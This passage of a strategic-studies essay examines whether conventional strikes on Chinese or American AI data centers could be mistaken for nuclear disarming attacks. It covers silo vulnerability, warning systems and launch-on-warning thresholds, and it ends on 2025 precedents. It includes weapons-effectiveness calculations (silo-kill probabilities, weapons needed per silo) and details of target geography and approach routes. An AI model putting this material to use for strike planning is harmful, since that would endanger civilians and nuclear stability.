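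The size of China's arsenal limits the second of these readings. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) cites a Pentagon finding that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024, so a salvo of 800 warheads at that time would have had to include conventional ones or decoys. This limit weakens as the stockpile grows. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Hu wants it to get there sooner.

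The number of nuclear-capable targets may also grow. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that 30 of the 76 B-52 bombers can carry only conventional weapons, a limit the United States adopted under New START. The treaty has expired, and the Air Force says it is ready to make every B-52 nuclear-capable again. A Chinese strike on one of those 30 bombers would not damage the nuclear force today, but it could in a few years, even though the aircraft and airfield would look the same.

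### Whether conventional weapons could destroy the silos

Conventional weapons can destroy bombers in the open, and whether they can destroy silos depends mostly on accuracy. This weakens a common argument for calm, that conventional weapons cannot disarm the United States.

In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) challenges the view that silos are safe from conventional attack. A weapon that burrows into the soil beside a silo before exploding can destroy the missile without breaking through the silo's heavy door, because the ground shock can throw the missile against the cage that suspends it and break it apart. Snyder compares this shock with the one that a nuclear explosion would cause and calculates that a Tomahawk's 1,000-pound charge must explode within 6.95 meters of an American silo's center to do the same harm.

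A standard formula turns that distance into a probability:

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((*R* ÷ CEP)²)

where *R* is the lethal radius and CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the weapons land. With a CEP of 3 meters, which the US government claims to beat, a Tomahawk has a 97.6 percent chance. Snyder finds that this matches or exceeds American nuclear warheads. Under pessimistic assumptions about the shock and with a CEP of 4 meters, it drops to 59 percent.

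Keeping the same lethal radius and changing only the accuracy gives very different results.

| CEP | Chance of destroying a silo with one weapon | Weapons per silo for a 90 percent chance | Weapons for 400 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 meters | 98% | 1 | 400 |
| 5 meters | 74% | 2 | 800 |
| 10 meters | 28% | 7 | 2,800 |
| 30 meters | 4% | 62 | 24,800 |

With a CEP of 5 meters, the 800 weapons of a large compute campaign could destroy all but about 27 of the 400 silo missiles. With a CEP of 30 meters, they would destroy only about 30. Soft targets require much less accuracy. If a fragmentation warhead could wreck an aircraft 50 meters away, an invented but plausible figure, a weapon with a 30-meter CEP would have about an 85 percent chance of wrecking its target. A transformer yard outside a data center would be similarly vulnerable. A moderately accurate missile could therefore be useful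 for slowing AI and for destroying parked bombers, yet almost useless against silos.

Snyder doubts that China or Russia has enough suitable cruise missiles to threaten the whole American silo force, but expects that they eventually will. Sanchez (2025) concludes in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* that American gliders could defeat silos about as well as nuclear ballistic missiles if they achieve their stated design accuracy. A Chinese glider that accurate would make a conventional warhead less reassuring to American officers than it is now. Snyder cautions, however, that without a direct hit, hypersonic weapons would need explosive charges as large as those of subsonic cruise missiles to do equal damage.

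The submarines are a stronger reason to doubt that a conventional strike could disarm the United States. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,370 warheads are on ballistic missiles and 300 are at bomber bases. The roughly 400 Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each, which leaves about 970 on submarine missiles. Even if China destroyed every silo and bomber and caught half of the submarine warheads in port, nearly 500 would survive at sea.

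But the limits of conventional warheads can reassure a president only once the president knows that the warheads are conventional, and no sensor can detect that before the first impact. Farley gives the example of a conventional missile aimed at the submarine base at Bangor, part of Naval Base Kitsap, which American officers cannot tell from a nuclear missile aimed at Seattle, a few dozen kilometers away. In a compute campaign, the attacker may have chosen conventional warheads precisely because they cannot disarm the victim, but the victim must still allow for the possibility that they are nuclear when deciding how to respond.

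Intelligence from before the launch could help the United States judge whether the missiles were nuclear. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so American intelligence might detect preparations for a large nuclear strike. If it had been watching the right bases and detected nothing, a nuclear attack would be less likely.

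### The American decision to launch

When American satellites detect a possible ICBM attack, officers at a warning center in Colorado judge whether it is real. If they think it is, the Pentagon's command center brings military leaders and then the president into a conference call, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. To order a launch, the president chooses one and reads a code from a card to prove his identity. No other official has to agree. Duty officers then send an encrypted order to the crews, who check it and turn their keys. The missiles can leave within minutes of the president's decision.

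The warning center mainly tells the president the number of missiles, their origin, their predicted impact areas and its level of confidence that North America is under attack. Advisers can add that China owns conventional ICBMs and that the apparent targets include data centers. But the call may leave only two or three minutes for the decision, and whether anyone raises these points depends heavily on whether they have practiced doing so. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Incoming* reports on a war game about Chinese conventional ICBMs, which at least brings the possibility to the attention of people who plan for such calls.

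The president can also decline to launch. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration kept the ability to launch under attack but wrote that the United States does not rely on it, because its forces can survive a first strike.

Under the rule from the Trident discussion, launching on warning looks better than waiting only if the odds of a disarming strike exceed *B* ÷ *s*. Here *B* is how many times as bad a mistaken nuclear war would be as losing the whole force, and *s* is the share of the force that could be lost by waiting. Bombers can take off without committing anyone to war, and submarines at sea are safe either way, so an early launch mainly saves the 400 warheads in silos. These are about 24 percent of the 1,670 strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, so *s* is about 0.24. If *B* is again 10, the president would need odds of about 42 to 1 before launching.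 The most alarming combination of a large salvo and an impact area near a base gave odds of only about 15 to 1.

Weapons aimed at command posts can overturn this result. If the president feared that waiting would leave nobody able to order retaliation, *s* would approach 1, and odds of 10 to 1 would be enough. Airborne command posts reduce that danger, and specially equipped aircraft can also launch the silo missiles if the launch centers are destroyed. A few missiles heading toward a command post may therefore put more pressure on an American president to launch than hundreds heading toward silos.

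### Cheyenne, Omaha and northern Virginia

While a missile's motor is burning, satellites can detect its direction but not its range, and some American data centers lie beyond nuclear bases on the same path from China. The shortest path from Beijing to Abilene, Texas, passes almost directly over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and close to F. E. Warren in Wyoming. For the first few minutes, a missile bound for OpenAI's campus in Abilene would look like one bound for the silos. After burnout, its speed would easily show whether it was headed for Montana or Texas, since the two targets are about 1,900 km apart.

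A strike on data centers in Cheyenne would be much harder to distinguish from an attack on nuclear forces. F. E. Warren Air Force Base, the headquarters of one of the three missile wings, borders the city. Microsoft has data centers on the edge of Cheyenne within a few kilometers of the base, and in 2025 the developers Tallgrass and Crusoe announced a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus south of the city. Near Omaha, Nebraska, Meta and Google have large data centers roughly 15 km from the headquarters of Strategic Command. The data center cluster in northern Virginia is about 40 km from the Pentagon.

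Suppose the radar's estimate of an impact point scatters around the true point in a bell curve, with a typical error of σ kilometers in each direction. For two possible targets *d* kilometers apart, the chance that the estimate falls nearer to the wrong one is

P(nearer to the wrong target) = Φ(−*d* ÷ 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The errors in the table are invented, and the separations are approximate.

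| Place | Separation | Error of 30 km | Error of 10 km | Error of 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne and F. E. Warren | 5 km | 47% | 40% | 11% |
| Omaha's data centers and Strategic Command | 15 km | 40% | 23% | Below 0.1% |
| Northern Virginia's data centers and the Pentagon | 40 km | 25% | 2% | Below 0.1% |

With a 10 km error, officers could usually distinguish an attack on northern Virginia's data centers from one on the Pentagon, but they could distinguish an attack on Cheyenne's data centers from one on the base barely better than chance. If several missiles were aimed at the same campus, officers could average their tracks to partly cancel random errors. Averaging would not remove an error that affects every track in the same way, such as one caused by a badly calibrated radar.

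The Cheyenne case is less dangerous than these percentages suggest. The wing's missiles are in silos away from the base, scattered across roughly 25,000 square kilometers of Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, and an attacker trying to disarm the wing would have to target those silos. If ten missiles were heading for Cheyenne and none for the silo fields, a disarming strike would be a poor explanation, even if officers could not tell whether the target was the base or the data centers.

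Omaha and northern Virginia lack that safeguard. A decapitation attack needs few weapons, and the data centers in both areas are near the headquarters it would target. Ten missiles heading for the Omaha suburbs and ten for the Washington area would look much like such an attack until the radar estimates became precise, which might never happen if the weapons were gliders. An attacker could spare both areas to make its campaign recognizable as an attack on data centers, but northern Virginia's computing would then survive.

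Even accurate tracking would leave the purpose of a strike unclear. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so officers who knew that missiles were heading for a commercial data center might still suspect that China meant to disrupt military command. A strike near Cheyenne or Omaha could also cut power to the neighboring military base. Backup generators would probably keep essential equipment running, but a command post that went silent for a minute after the first impacts would look like the beginning of a decapitation attack.

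### A campaign that Washington thinks impossible

There is a good case that China could not carry out a large compute campaign with the weapons it is known to have. Under the delay model, China would have to hit considerably more sites than the United States would. The DF-27 cannot reach most of them, China's submarines would need to be in two oceans, and its long-range bomber is still in development. A strike with a few dozen refitted ICBMs or an attack with smuggled drones seems more feasible, but the ICBM strike might be too small to delay American AI by years, and the drone attack would depend on many agents working undetected.

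This makes a large campaign less likely, but also harder to recognize. In the earlier example, a large salvo raised the odds of a disarming strike by a factor of only 1.5, because a compute campaign might well open the same way. Suppose instead that American intelligence believes China has about 50 conventional ICBMs, and satellites then detect 200 launches. Officers might estimate a 1 percent chance of seeing that many launches in a compute campaign and a 60 percent chance in a disarming strike, though both figures are invented. The salvo would then multiply the odds of a disarming strike by 60. If the two had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds would now be 60 to 1, above the 42 to 1 at which the earlier rule favored launching.

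On the earlier assumptions, radar tracks showing no nuclear base in any predicted impact area would divide the odds by 45, to about 1.3 to 1. A president might have good reason to launch on the count alone, but not after seeing those tracks. Including Cheyenne or Omaha in the campaign could remove that protection by putting a nuclear base in a predicted impact area.

Secrecy would make the problem worse for China. If it quietly built several hundred conventional ICBMs to preserve surprise, American officers would be relying on an outdated estimate of its arsenal when the missiles launched, and would be more likely to assume they were nuclear. Testing the missiles openly and basing them apart from nuclear ones would reduce that risk, but it would also give American companies time to disperse their chips and give the Air Force reason to worry about the safety of its bombers.

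## An American campaign against Chinese data centers

The United States already has weapons that could reach any data center in China. An American campaign would rely on bombers, cruise missiles and perhaps hypersonic gliders, so Chinese officers might detect very little before the first explosions. The United States has no long-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, whose paths would reveal where they were going to land. Geography partly makes up for this, because China's inland data centers are hundreds of kilometers from its new missile silos, while those in Cheyenne are a few kilometers from an American missile base.

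### Which American weapons can be nuclear

| Weapon | Nuclear role in late 2026 | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| B-2 stealth bomber | Nuclear and conventional | The B-21 will replace it |
| B-21 stealth bomber | Not yet in service | It will have both roles |
| B-52 bomber | 46 of 76 aircraft can carry nuclear weapons | The Air Force could convert the other 30 |
| B-1B bomber | None | No nuclear role planned |
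| Air-launched cruise missiles | Separate nuclear and conventional types | A new nuclear type will replace the old one |
| Tomahawk cruise missile, from ships and submarines | Conventional only | The Navy plans a separate nuclear missile |
| Hypersonic glider | Conventional only | No nuclear version planned |

Every American aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one, as Acton points out in his 2020 report. The only apparent exception in American history, the B-58, retired in 1970. The Air Force doesn't separate its dual-capable aircraft into nuclear and conventional units or bases, so a Chinese analyst who sees a B-2 take off can't tell from its base whether it is carrying nuclear weapons.

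A B-2 can carry sixteen 2,000-pound conventional bombs or sixteen nuclear ones. Three B-2s could deliver the 40 weapons in the low estimate for a compute campaign, or 48 nuclear bombs. The high estimate of 800 weapons would take 50 B-2 flights. The Air Force has only about 19 B-2s, so it would have to send them in several rounds or also use other aircraft.

B-21s will create the same ambiguity, and there will be more of them. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the first aircraft should arrive at their base in South Dakota in 2027, but that the Air Force has not said they will be able to carry nuclear weapons by then.

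American surface ships and attack submarines have carried no nuclear weapons since the early 1990s, so any Tomahawk they launch now is conventional. The planned nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, due in the 2030s at the earliest, would make it uncertain whether a cruise missile launched at sea was nuclear or conventional. If one vessel carries both kinds of weapon, Acton expects "acute and probably irresolvable ambiguity".

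According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times* in 2022 that it is virtually impossible to tell whether a Tomahawk in flight is nuclear, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. An officer who believed this could mistake a conventional Tomahawk for a nuclear one today, although the nuclear version no longer exists.

The misreading could also begin before any aircraft attacked. A bomber campaign would need tankers, munitions and crews at forward bases, and Chinese satellites could watch them gather for weeks. China told other governments in 2026 that it raises the alert of its nuclear forces when under nuclear threat, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If Chinese leaders took the bombers for a nuclear threat, they would order warheads fitted to missiles before the first strike. China would then have many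 more weapons ready to launch while its officers were trying to interpret the attack.

### Inland computing and the silo fields

Since 2020 China has been building three large fields of silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in its northern deserts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 120 silos near Yumen in Gansu province, 110 near Hami in Xinjiang, and 90 in the Yulin field, west of Ordos in Inner Mongolia. Each field covers roughly 800 to 1,100 square kilometers, with the silos about three kilometers apart.

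A Chinese government plan from 2022 moves computing inland to some of the same provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot, has the large Huawei site that Epoch AI compared with the world's largest data center. Other computing hubs are at Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia, and developers have planned AI data centers in Yiwu county, northeast of the city of Hami. The table gives the approximate distance from each location to the nearest of the three silo fields. The flight times assume a bomber flying at 900 km per hour and a glider at 2 km per second.

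| Computing site | Nearest new silo field | Distance | Bomber's flight between them | Glider's flight between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu, Xinjiang | Hami | 200 km | 13 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Yulin | 300 km | 20 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | Yulin | 380 km | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Qingyang, Gansu | Yulin | 490 km | 33 minutes | 4 minutes |

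China's silo fields and computing hubs are farther apart than a list of provinces would suggest. Gansu has both, but its silo field at Yumen is about 1,100 km from its computing hub at Qingyang. If the United States attacked with ballistic missiles, these distances would be large enough for China to tell which kind of site was the target. With a typical radar error of 30 km, the formula used for Cheyenne and Omaha gives a chance of less than one in a million of confusing Horinger with the Yulin silos.

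But bombers and gliders can turn. A bomber that crosses the coast near Tianjin and flies west at about the latitude of Beijing passes close to Horinger and reaches the Yulin silos about 20 minutes later. Until it attacks Horinger or flies past, an officer following it on radar can't tell which one it is heading for. Bombers also take indirect routes to avoid air defenses, so their heading at any moment is weak evidence of their target.

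Gliders leave even less time. One launched from a ship southeast of Okinawa would fly about 2,400 km to reach Horinger, 2,600 km to reach the Yulin silo field and 3,500 km to reach Yumen. If the deployed weapon can fly as far as the test glider did in 2017, more than 3,700 km, all three targets would be in range, and China couldn't rule any of them out from satellite detection of the booster alone. By the time the glider dived on Horinger, a second one headed for the Yulin silos might be two or three minutes from impact.

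A cruise missile fired at a Chinese data center could be mistaken for an attack on missile silos at some sites but not at others. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach the silo fields. That is clearly true of Yumen and Hami, which are 2,400 km and 2,800 km from the middle of the Yellow Sea, because a Tomahawk flies about 1,600 km. But the Yulin field is about 1,500 km from the same point, so it is out of reach only if China keeps American ships and submarines out of those waters. A Tomahawk approaching Horinger could therefore be headed for the Yulin silos.

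China also keeps its central stock of warheads inland, under the Qinling mountains roughly 200 km south of Qingyang. In peacetime, nearly all Chinese warheads are in storage rather than on missiles, so an attacker might disarm much of the force by sealing the tunnels of a few storage sites, which would take far fewer weapons than destroying the silos. A few bombers flying toward Qingyang could look like the start of such an attack. Striking data centers around Beijing would raise the problem already described for northern Virginia, since China's political and military leaders are nearby.

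### Forty or eight hundred weapons against China's forces

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads in 2026. It counts 475 ICBM launchers, of which more than 300 may have missiles. Together, those missiles could deliver over 400 warheads. Six submarines can each carry 12 missiles, and about 100 warheads are for regional-range missiles. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its 320 new silos, although the Bulletin found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China is also increasing its silos for older liquid-fuel missiles from 18 to 48.

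The next table applies the earlier calculations for American silos to Chinese ones and assumes that both are equally hard.

| Silos attacked | Number | Weapons needed at two per silo (nuclear, or conventional with a 5-meter CEP) | Conventional weapons needed with a 10-meter CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silos that hold missiles, on the Pentagon's estimate | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| All silos in the three new fields | 320 | 640 | 2,240 |
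| The same, plus 48 liquid-fuel silos | 368 | 736 | About 2,600 |

At the high estimate, a campaign against Chinese data centers would use 800 weapons. That would be enough to aim two accurate weapons at every Chinese silo, with 64 left over for submarine ports and command posts. In the American case, 800 weapons only just covered the loaded silos. A campaign of 40 weapons could cover at most 20 silos, so it would threaten China's forces mainly if it targeted warhead stores or leaders.

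Chinese officers might never be able to make this comparison, because they would see aircraft, not weapons. They would also have to consider a third explanation, that a general conventional war was starting. Foreign Policy's *Is the U.S. Ready for War with China?* (2025) describes an imagined American defense of Taiwan that opens with more than 33,000 guided weapons aimed at over 8,500 places. Eight hundred weapons would be about 2 percent of that. An officer who expected an American war to look like this might take a large compute campaign for its first hour rather than for a disarming strike.

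A Chinese leader would more urgently need to know whether the campaign was a disarming strike if little of the nuclear force would survive while the leader waited. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American nuclear strike on China's missiles. With current forces, no silo survives in the model. Even if China loads all its new silos over the next decade, only two or three of those missiles would survive. Mobile missiles on high alert do better, but a strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads.

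Under the earlier *B* ÷ *s* rule, the decision to launch on warning depends heavily on whether Chinese leaders believe such figures. The silos may account for up to 160 of China's 620 warheads. A leader who thinks waiting endangers only those warheads would launch only if the odds of a disarming strike exceeded 39 to 1 (*s* is 0.26 and *B* is again 10). A leader who expects to lose nine-tenths of the force by waiting would need only 11 to 1. The most alarming salvo in the earlier examples gave odds of about 15 to 1, so the first leader would wait and the second would launch. This applies only after China has fitted warheads to its missiles, since launching an unarmed missile early has no benefit.

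CSIS doesn't conclude that the United States could safely try to disarm China. A nuclear strike would use up too many of the warheads America reserves for Russia, its conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach the silo fields, and its aircraft might not control the sky. These obstacles make a disarming strike less likely, which should lower the odds a Chinese leader initially assigns to one.

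### What China's warning system can see

Acton wrote in 2020 that only the United States and Russia could respond before incoming weapons landed. At the time, China had few of the necessary sensors. It now has three to five warning satellites and at least seven large radars at six sites, according to *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026). The radars can reportedly detect missiles at about 4,000 km. The Pentagon believes the satellites can spot an ICBM about 90 seconds after launch and that a command center can receive the alert within three or four minutes.

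China has also practiced launching quickly. In a 2021 exercise, commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill its soldiers in five minutes. The battalion fired its missile on the spot instead of trying to escape. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, and that the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could do the same from many silos.

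It is less clear whether China has adopted launch on warning as a policy. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, ready missiles and command arrangements for a rudimentary version, but does not appear to have adopted it yet. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably adopting it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cautions that China might use the same preparations to launch quickly during a crisis without relying on warning alone.

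China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first doesn't settle the matter either. A 2013 Chinese military textbook allows a counterstrike once China has established that nuclear missiles are on their way. But Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2019 that launching on warning would violate the promise. On the textbook's reading, a sincere leader could keep the promise and still start a nuclear war by mistaking conventional missiles for nuclear ones.

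Acton's statement is therefore out of date for ballistic missiles, because China could probably now attempt at least a crude launch on warning against them. It still holds for bombers and cruise missiles. The Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese military writers discuss detecting these weapons to shoot them down, not to launch nuclear missiles before they arrive. Bomber and cruise missile engines give off much less heat than a rocket, and one Chinese analyst admitted that people can't keep up with the satellite images they would have to search for stealth aircraft.

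Gliders are the exception, because rockets launch them. If an American campaign used 20 gliders and 100 bomber loads of bombs, China's satellites might detect only the 20 boosters. At 2 km per second, a glider would take about 20 minutes to reach Horinger from southeast of Okinawa. If Chinese leaders were alerted after four minutes, they would know for about 16 minutes that missiles were coming but not where they would land. Using aircraft reduces the risk of a hasty launch, but an attacker who added a few gliders to destroy important targets quickly would lose much of that protection.

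China's safeguards against misreading such an alert may be weak. Chinese engineers want software to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, which is faster than having officers compare satellite and radar data. The Jamestown Foundation warns that officers might then be unable to tell whether two independent sensors agreed. That cross-check matters most for false alarms, since a glider's booster is a real missile that both satellites and radars would detect.

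### Radars, air defenses and communications

To reach data centers deep inside China, an attacker might first have to hit systems that nuclear forces also use. A B-2 may be able to slip between radars, but bombers without stealth would need to launch missiles from far away or have other aircraft destroy the defenses first. The common long-range version of the American air-launched conventional missile flies roughly 900 km, so a bomber over the middle of the Yellow Sea could not hit Horinger, about 1,200 km away. It would have to fly closer, into range of China's fighters and air defense missiles.

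China's armed forces treat detecting ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as one task, which a 2020 military textbook calls strategic early warning. Air defense and missile warning radars may therefore report to the same command centers over the same cables. Destroying those links to open a route for bombers could leave China's leaders unable to detect incoming missiles or contact their own missile crews.

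Acton and his colleagues called this danger misinterpreted warning. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that even limited strikes on warning systems could undermine a state's ability to monitor nuclear attacks. His main example is American sensors, but China has far fewer. Gorgoń notes that because China has three to five satellites, losing one could blind the system.

Acton adds that hacking could cause the same mistake. The United States might break into a Chinese air defense network only to read data for planning its bombers' route. Chinese engineers who found the intruders could not easily rule out that they would use the same access to shut the system down a minute later.

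An attacker could avoid some of this. China's large warning radars detect missiles high above the atmosphere at long range and are much less useful for finding low-flying aircraft. A campaign against data centers could leave all of these radars intact, while an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have good reason to destroy them. If Chinese officers saw that local air defenses had been hit but every large radar still worked, they would have useful evidence that no nuclear strike was coming.

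Sparing China's warning radars might be hardest near Qingyang. Cheng lists a large one outside Pingliang, about 90 km from the Qingyang data centers. Bombs aimed at the data centers would not hit the radar by accident, but they could cut its power or communications if it shared lines with the data centers. An attacker could choose not to strike Qingyang, but that would leave one of China's computing hubs intact.

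Mobile missiles present a harder choice. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and reach the American air bases on Guam. If the United States flew bombers from Guam, it would want to destroy those launchers early. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has about 100 nuclear warheads for the DF-26, so perhaps a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. If so, American aircraft that destroyed ten launchers at random would have about a 98 percent chance of destroying at least one with a nuclear role.

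The actual chance may be lower, because Acton found that China seemed to keep its nuclear and conventional launch brigades apart. But the Bulletin names one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, that reportedly has both roles. Such losses would damage China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the Americans had intended that.

### Talmadge's argument and its critics

In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge makes the best-known case that China could misread an American conventional campaign. She argues that the campaign would do real damage to China's ability to retaliate, and that wartime fear would make the damage look worse. Chinese leaders could then reasonably believe that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or was preparing to attack them with nuclear ones. She thinks they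 might see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

Her later article, republished in Al Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, adds that Beijing might see the loss of its arsenal as a prelude to regime change. Her argument requires Chinese leaders to mistake the purpose of the attack and then decide that nuclear weapons would help, and only the first of these steps is a problem of recognition.

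Most of her critics question whether a leader would decide to use nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders who fear for their weapons almost always have other choices. They ask why starting a nuclear war with a stronger opponent would ever be the least bad option. This is a serious objection to the prediction of nuclear use, but a leader who accepted it could still misread what the Americans were doing.

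Their historical evidence is more directly relevant to recognition. They find that during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, states used dual-capable weapons or threatened to use them for decades without making leaders fear a disarming strike. In none of those conflicts did hundreds of weapons land deep inside a nuclear power's territory, so the cases are better evidence about a small campaign than a large one.

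In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, disputes Talmadge's assumption that the United States would immediately launch a full-scale air and missile assault. He also says the chances of nuclear use are very small. His point about restraint would not apply to a compute campaign, because its purpose is to destroy targets in the interior, and an attacker worried that China would rebuild would want to hit many of them on the first day.

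In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) examines the survivability of China's forces and command system and judges the risk that a major conventional war would escalate inadvertently to be "extremely low". CSIS based its pessimistic estimates of missile survival on an earlier model of Wu's, so the disagreement is about more than how many missiles would survive. Wu's judgment also depends on both sides taking precautions and exercising restraint. That condition might not hold if a state were bombing data centers near silo fields and warning radars.

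The critics have the stronger argument on whether China would respond with nuclear weapons. But Talmadge's worry about recognition has grown stronger, because Chinese leaders have come to expect an attack on their nuclear forces. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, concludes from Chinese sources that fear for the survival of these forces is the main reason for the buildup. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, notes that American debates about disarming an enemy, and official plans to limit the damage from its retaliation, have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington prepares to fight nuclear wars.

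AI has become part of this fear. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Many of the researchers worry that American AI could find and help destroy China's missiles faster than China could respond. If Chinese leaders share this view, they could see the data centers as part of the nuclear balance. They might correctly recognize that the strikes were meant to preserve America's lead in AI and still regard them as the first stage of a slower effort to disarm China. That belief would be wrong if the United States wanted only to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, but China could not rule it out from radar tracks.

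### Whether stealth would reassure China

There is a good case that China would recognize that the attack was not a disarming strike. Bombers and cruise missiles take hours to arrive, while ballistic missiles take minutes, so China could not launch on warning of them with its present system and would have to wait for the first explosions. Those would be conventional explosions at data centers hundreds of kilometers from any silo. A disarming strike would also probably need fast ballistic missiles from submarines to hit three silo fields before China could respond. If bombs were falling on Horinger and China's satellites had detected no such launches, Chinese officers could reasonably conclude that the attack was not meant to disarm them.

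Each hour that passed without a strike on the silos would strengthen this conclusion, as mobile missiles left their garrisons. China's practice of storing warheads separately from missiles also helps, because in peacetime few missiles could be launched immediately even if a leader panicked.

Stealth strengthens the first part of this case, since an undetected bomber can't trigger a hasty launch and may not need escorts to destroy radars and communications. But after the first bombs fall, stealth makes the situation harder for Chinese officers to interpret. If they had no warning of the aircraft over Horinger, they have no reason to trust a clear radar screen as evidence that there are no aircraft over the Yulin silos.

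A clear radar screen is much weaker evidence against a disarming strike when the defender knows its radars are likely to miss the aircraft. Suppose that bombers would already be near the silos in a disarming strike but not in a compute campaign, that the two initially seem equally likely, and that radar has a probability *p* of detecting bombers near the silos. If officers see none there, they should multiply the odds of a disarming strike by 1 − *p*. With ordinary bombers and a *p* of 0.9, the probability of a disarming strike falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. With stealth bombers and a *p* of 0.1, it falls only to 47 percent. These values of *p* are invented for illustration.

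An American planner who wanted China to read the attack correctly would have no ideal aircraft. The B-1B has no nuclear role and Chinese radars could follow it, but other forces would first have to attack China's air defenses to protect it. The B-2 could leave those defenses alone, but it can carry nuclear bombs and China probably couldn't track it. For a single raid on one or two sites, the B-2 seems less likely to cause a disastrous misreading, because the raid would be over before Chinese leaders had to guess the next target. In a campaign lasting weeks, they would have to wonder every night whether undetected bombers were approaching their missile silos, so visible aircraft with no nuclear role would be more reassuring.

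## Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025

No state has yet bombed another's data centers to slow its AI, but governments have recently had to interpret conventional attacks that involved nuclear forces or nuclear-capable missiles. In November 2024 Russia launched the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile, at Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so this case concerns how the United States, as an onlooker, interpreted the launch. In May 2025 India fired missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to destroy some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. No government is known to have mistaken any of these attacks for a nuclear one.

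### Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks. The trucks stopped near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. President Volodymyr Zelensky put their number at 117. Russia's defense ministry reported attacks in five regions and admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two of them. The bases in those two regions were Olenya, in the Arctic, and Belaya, in Siberia, which is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The losses included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and had been firing conventional ones at Ukraine.

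Russia had widened its declared conditions for nuclear use seven months earlier. One condition is an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces, and an attack on nuclear-capable bombers comes close to meeting it. The policy also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which could describe Ukraine and its Western backers. The attack fits the newer condition about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones less well, because that condition requires the weapons to cross Russia's border and these drones took off inside the country.

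Russia's response was entirely conventional. The defense ministry called the raid a terrorist attack, but Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day. On the night of June 5, Russia fired 407 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. Russia also moved bombers to other bases. No government publicly reported that Russia had raised its nuclear alert level.

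Russian leaders had good reasons not to read the raid as the start of a disarming strike. The attacker had no nuclear weapons, and most of Russia's arsenal was never in danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated in 2025 that bombers accounted for about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. A leader who expected to lose every bomber by waiting would have risked 12 percent of those warheads. Under the *B* ÷ *s* rule, with *B* at 10, that leader would have needed odds of about 85 to 1 before launching.

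The raid also gave Russia no warning on which to launch, since leaders probably learned of the attack when aircraft were already burning.

Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said the raid had increased the risk of escalation because it struck part of Russia's nuclear forces. He also repeated early reports, apparently false, of an attack on Severomorsk, the headquarters of the fleet that operates many of Russia's nuclear missile submarines. If Ukraine had hit both bombers and submarines that morning, the raid would have looked much more like an attempt to disarm Russia.

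### India's missiles at Nur Khan

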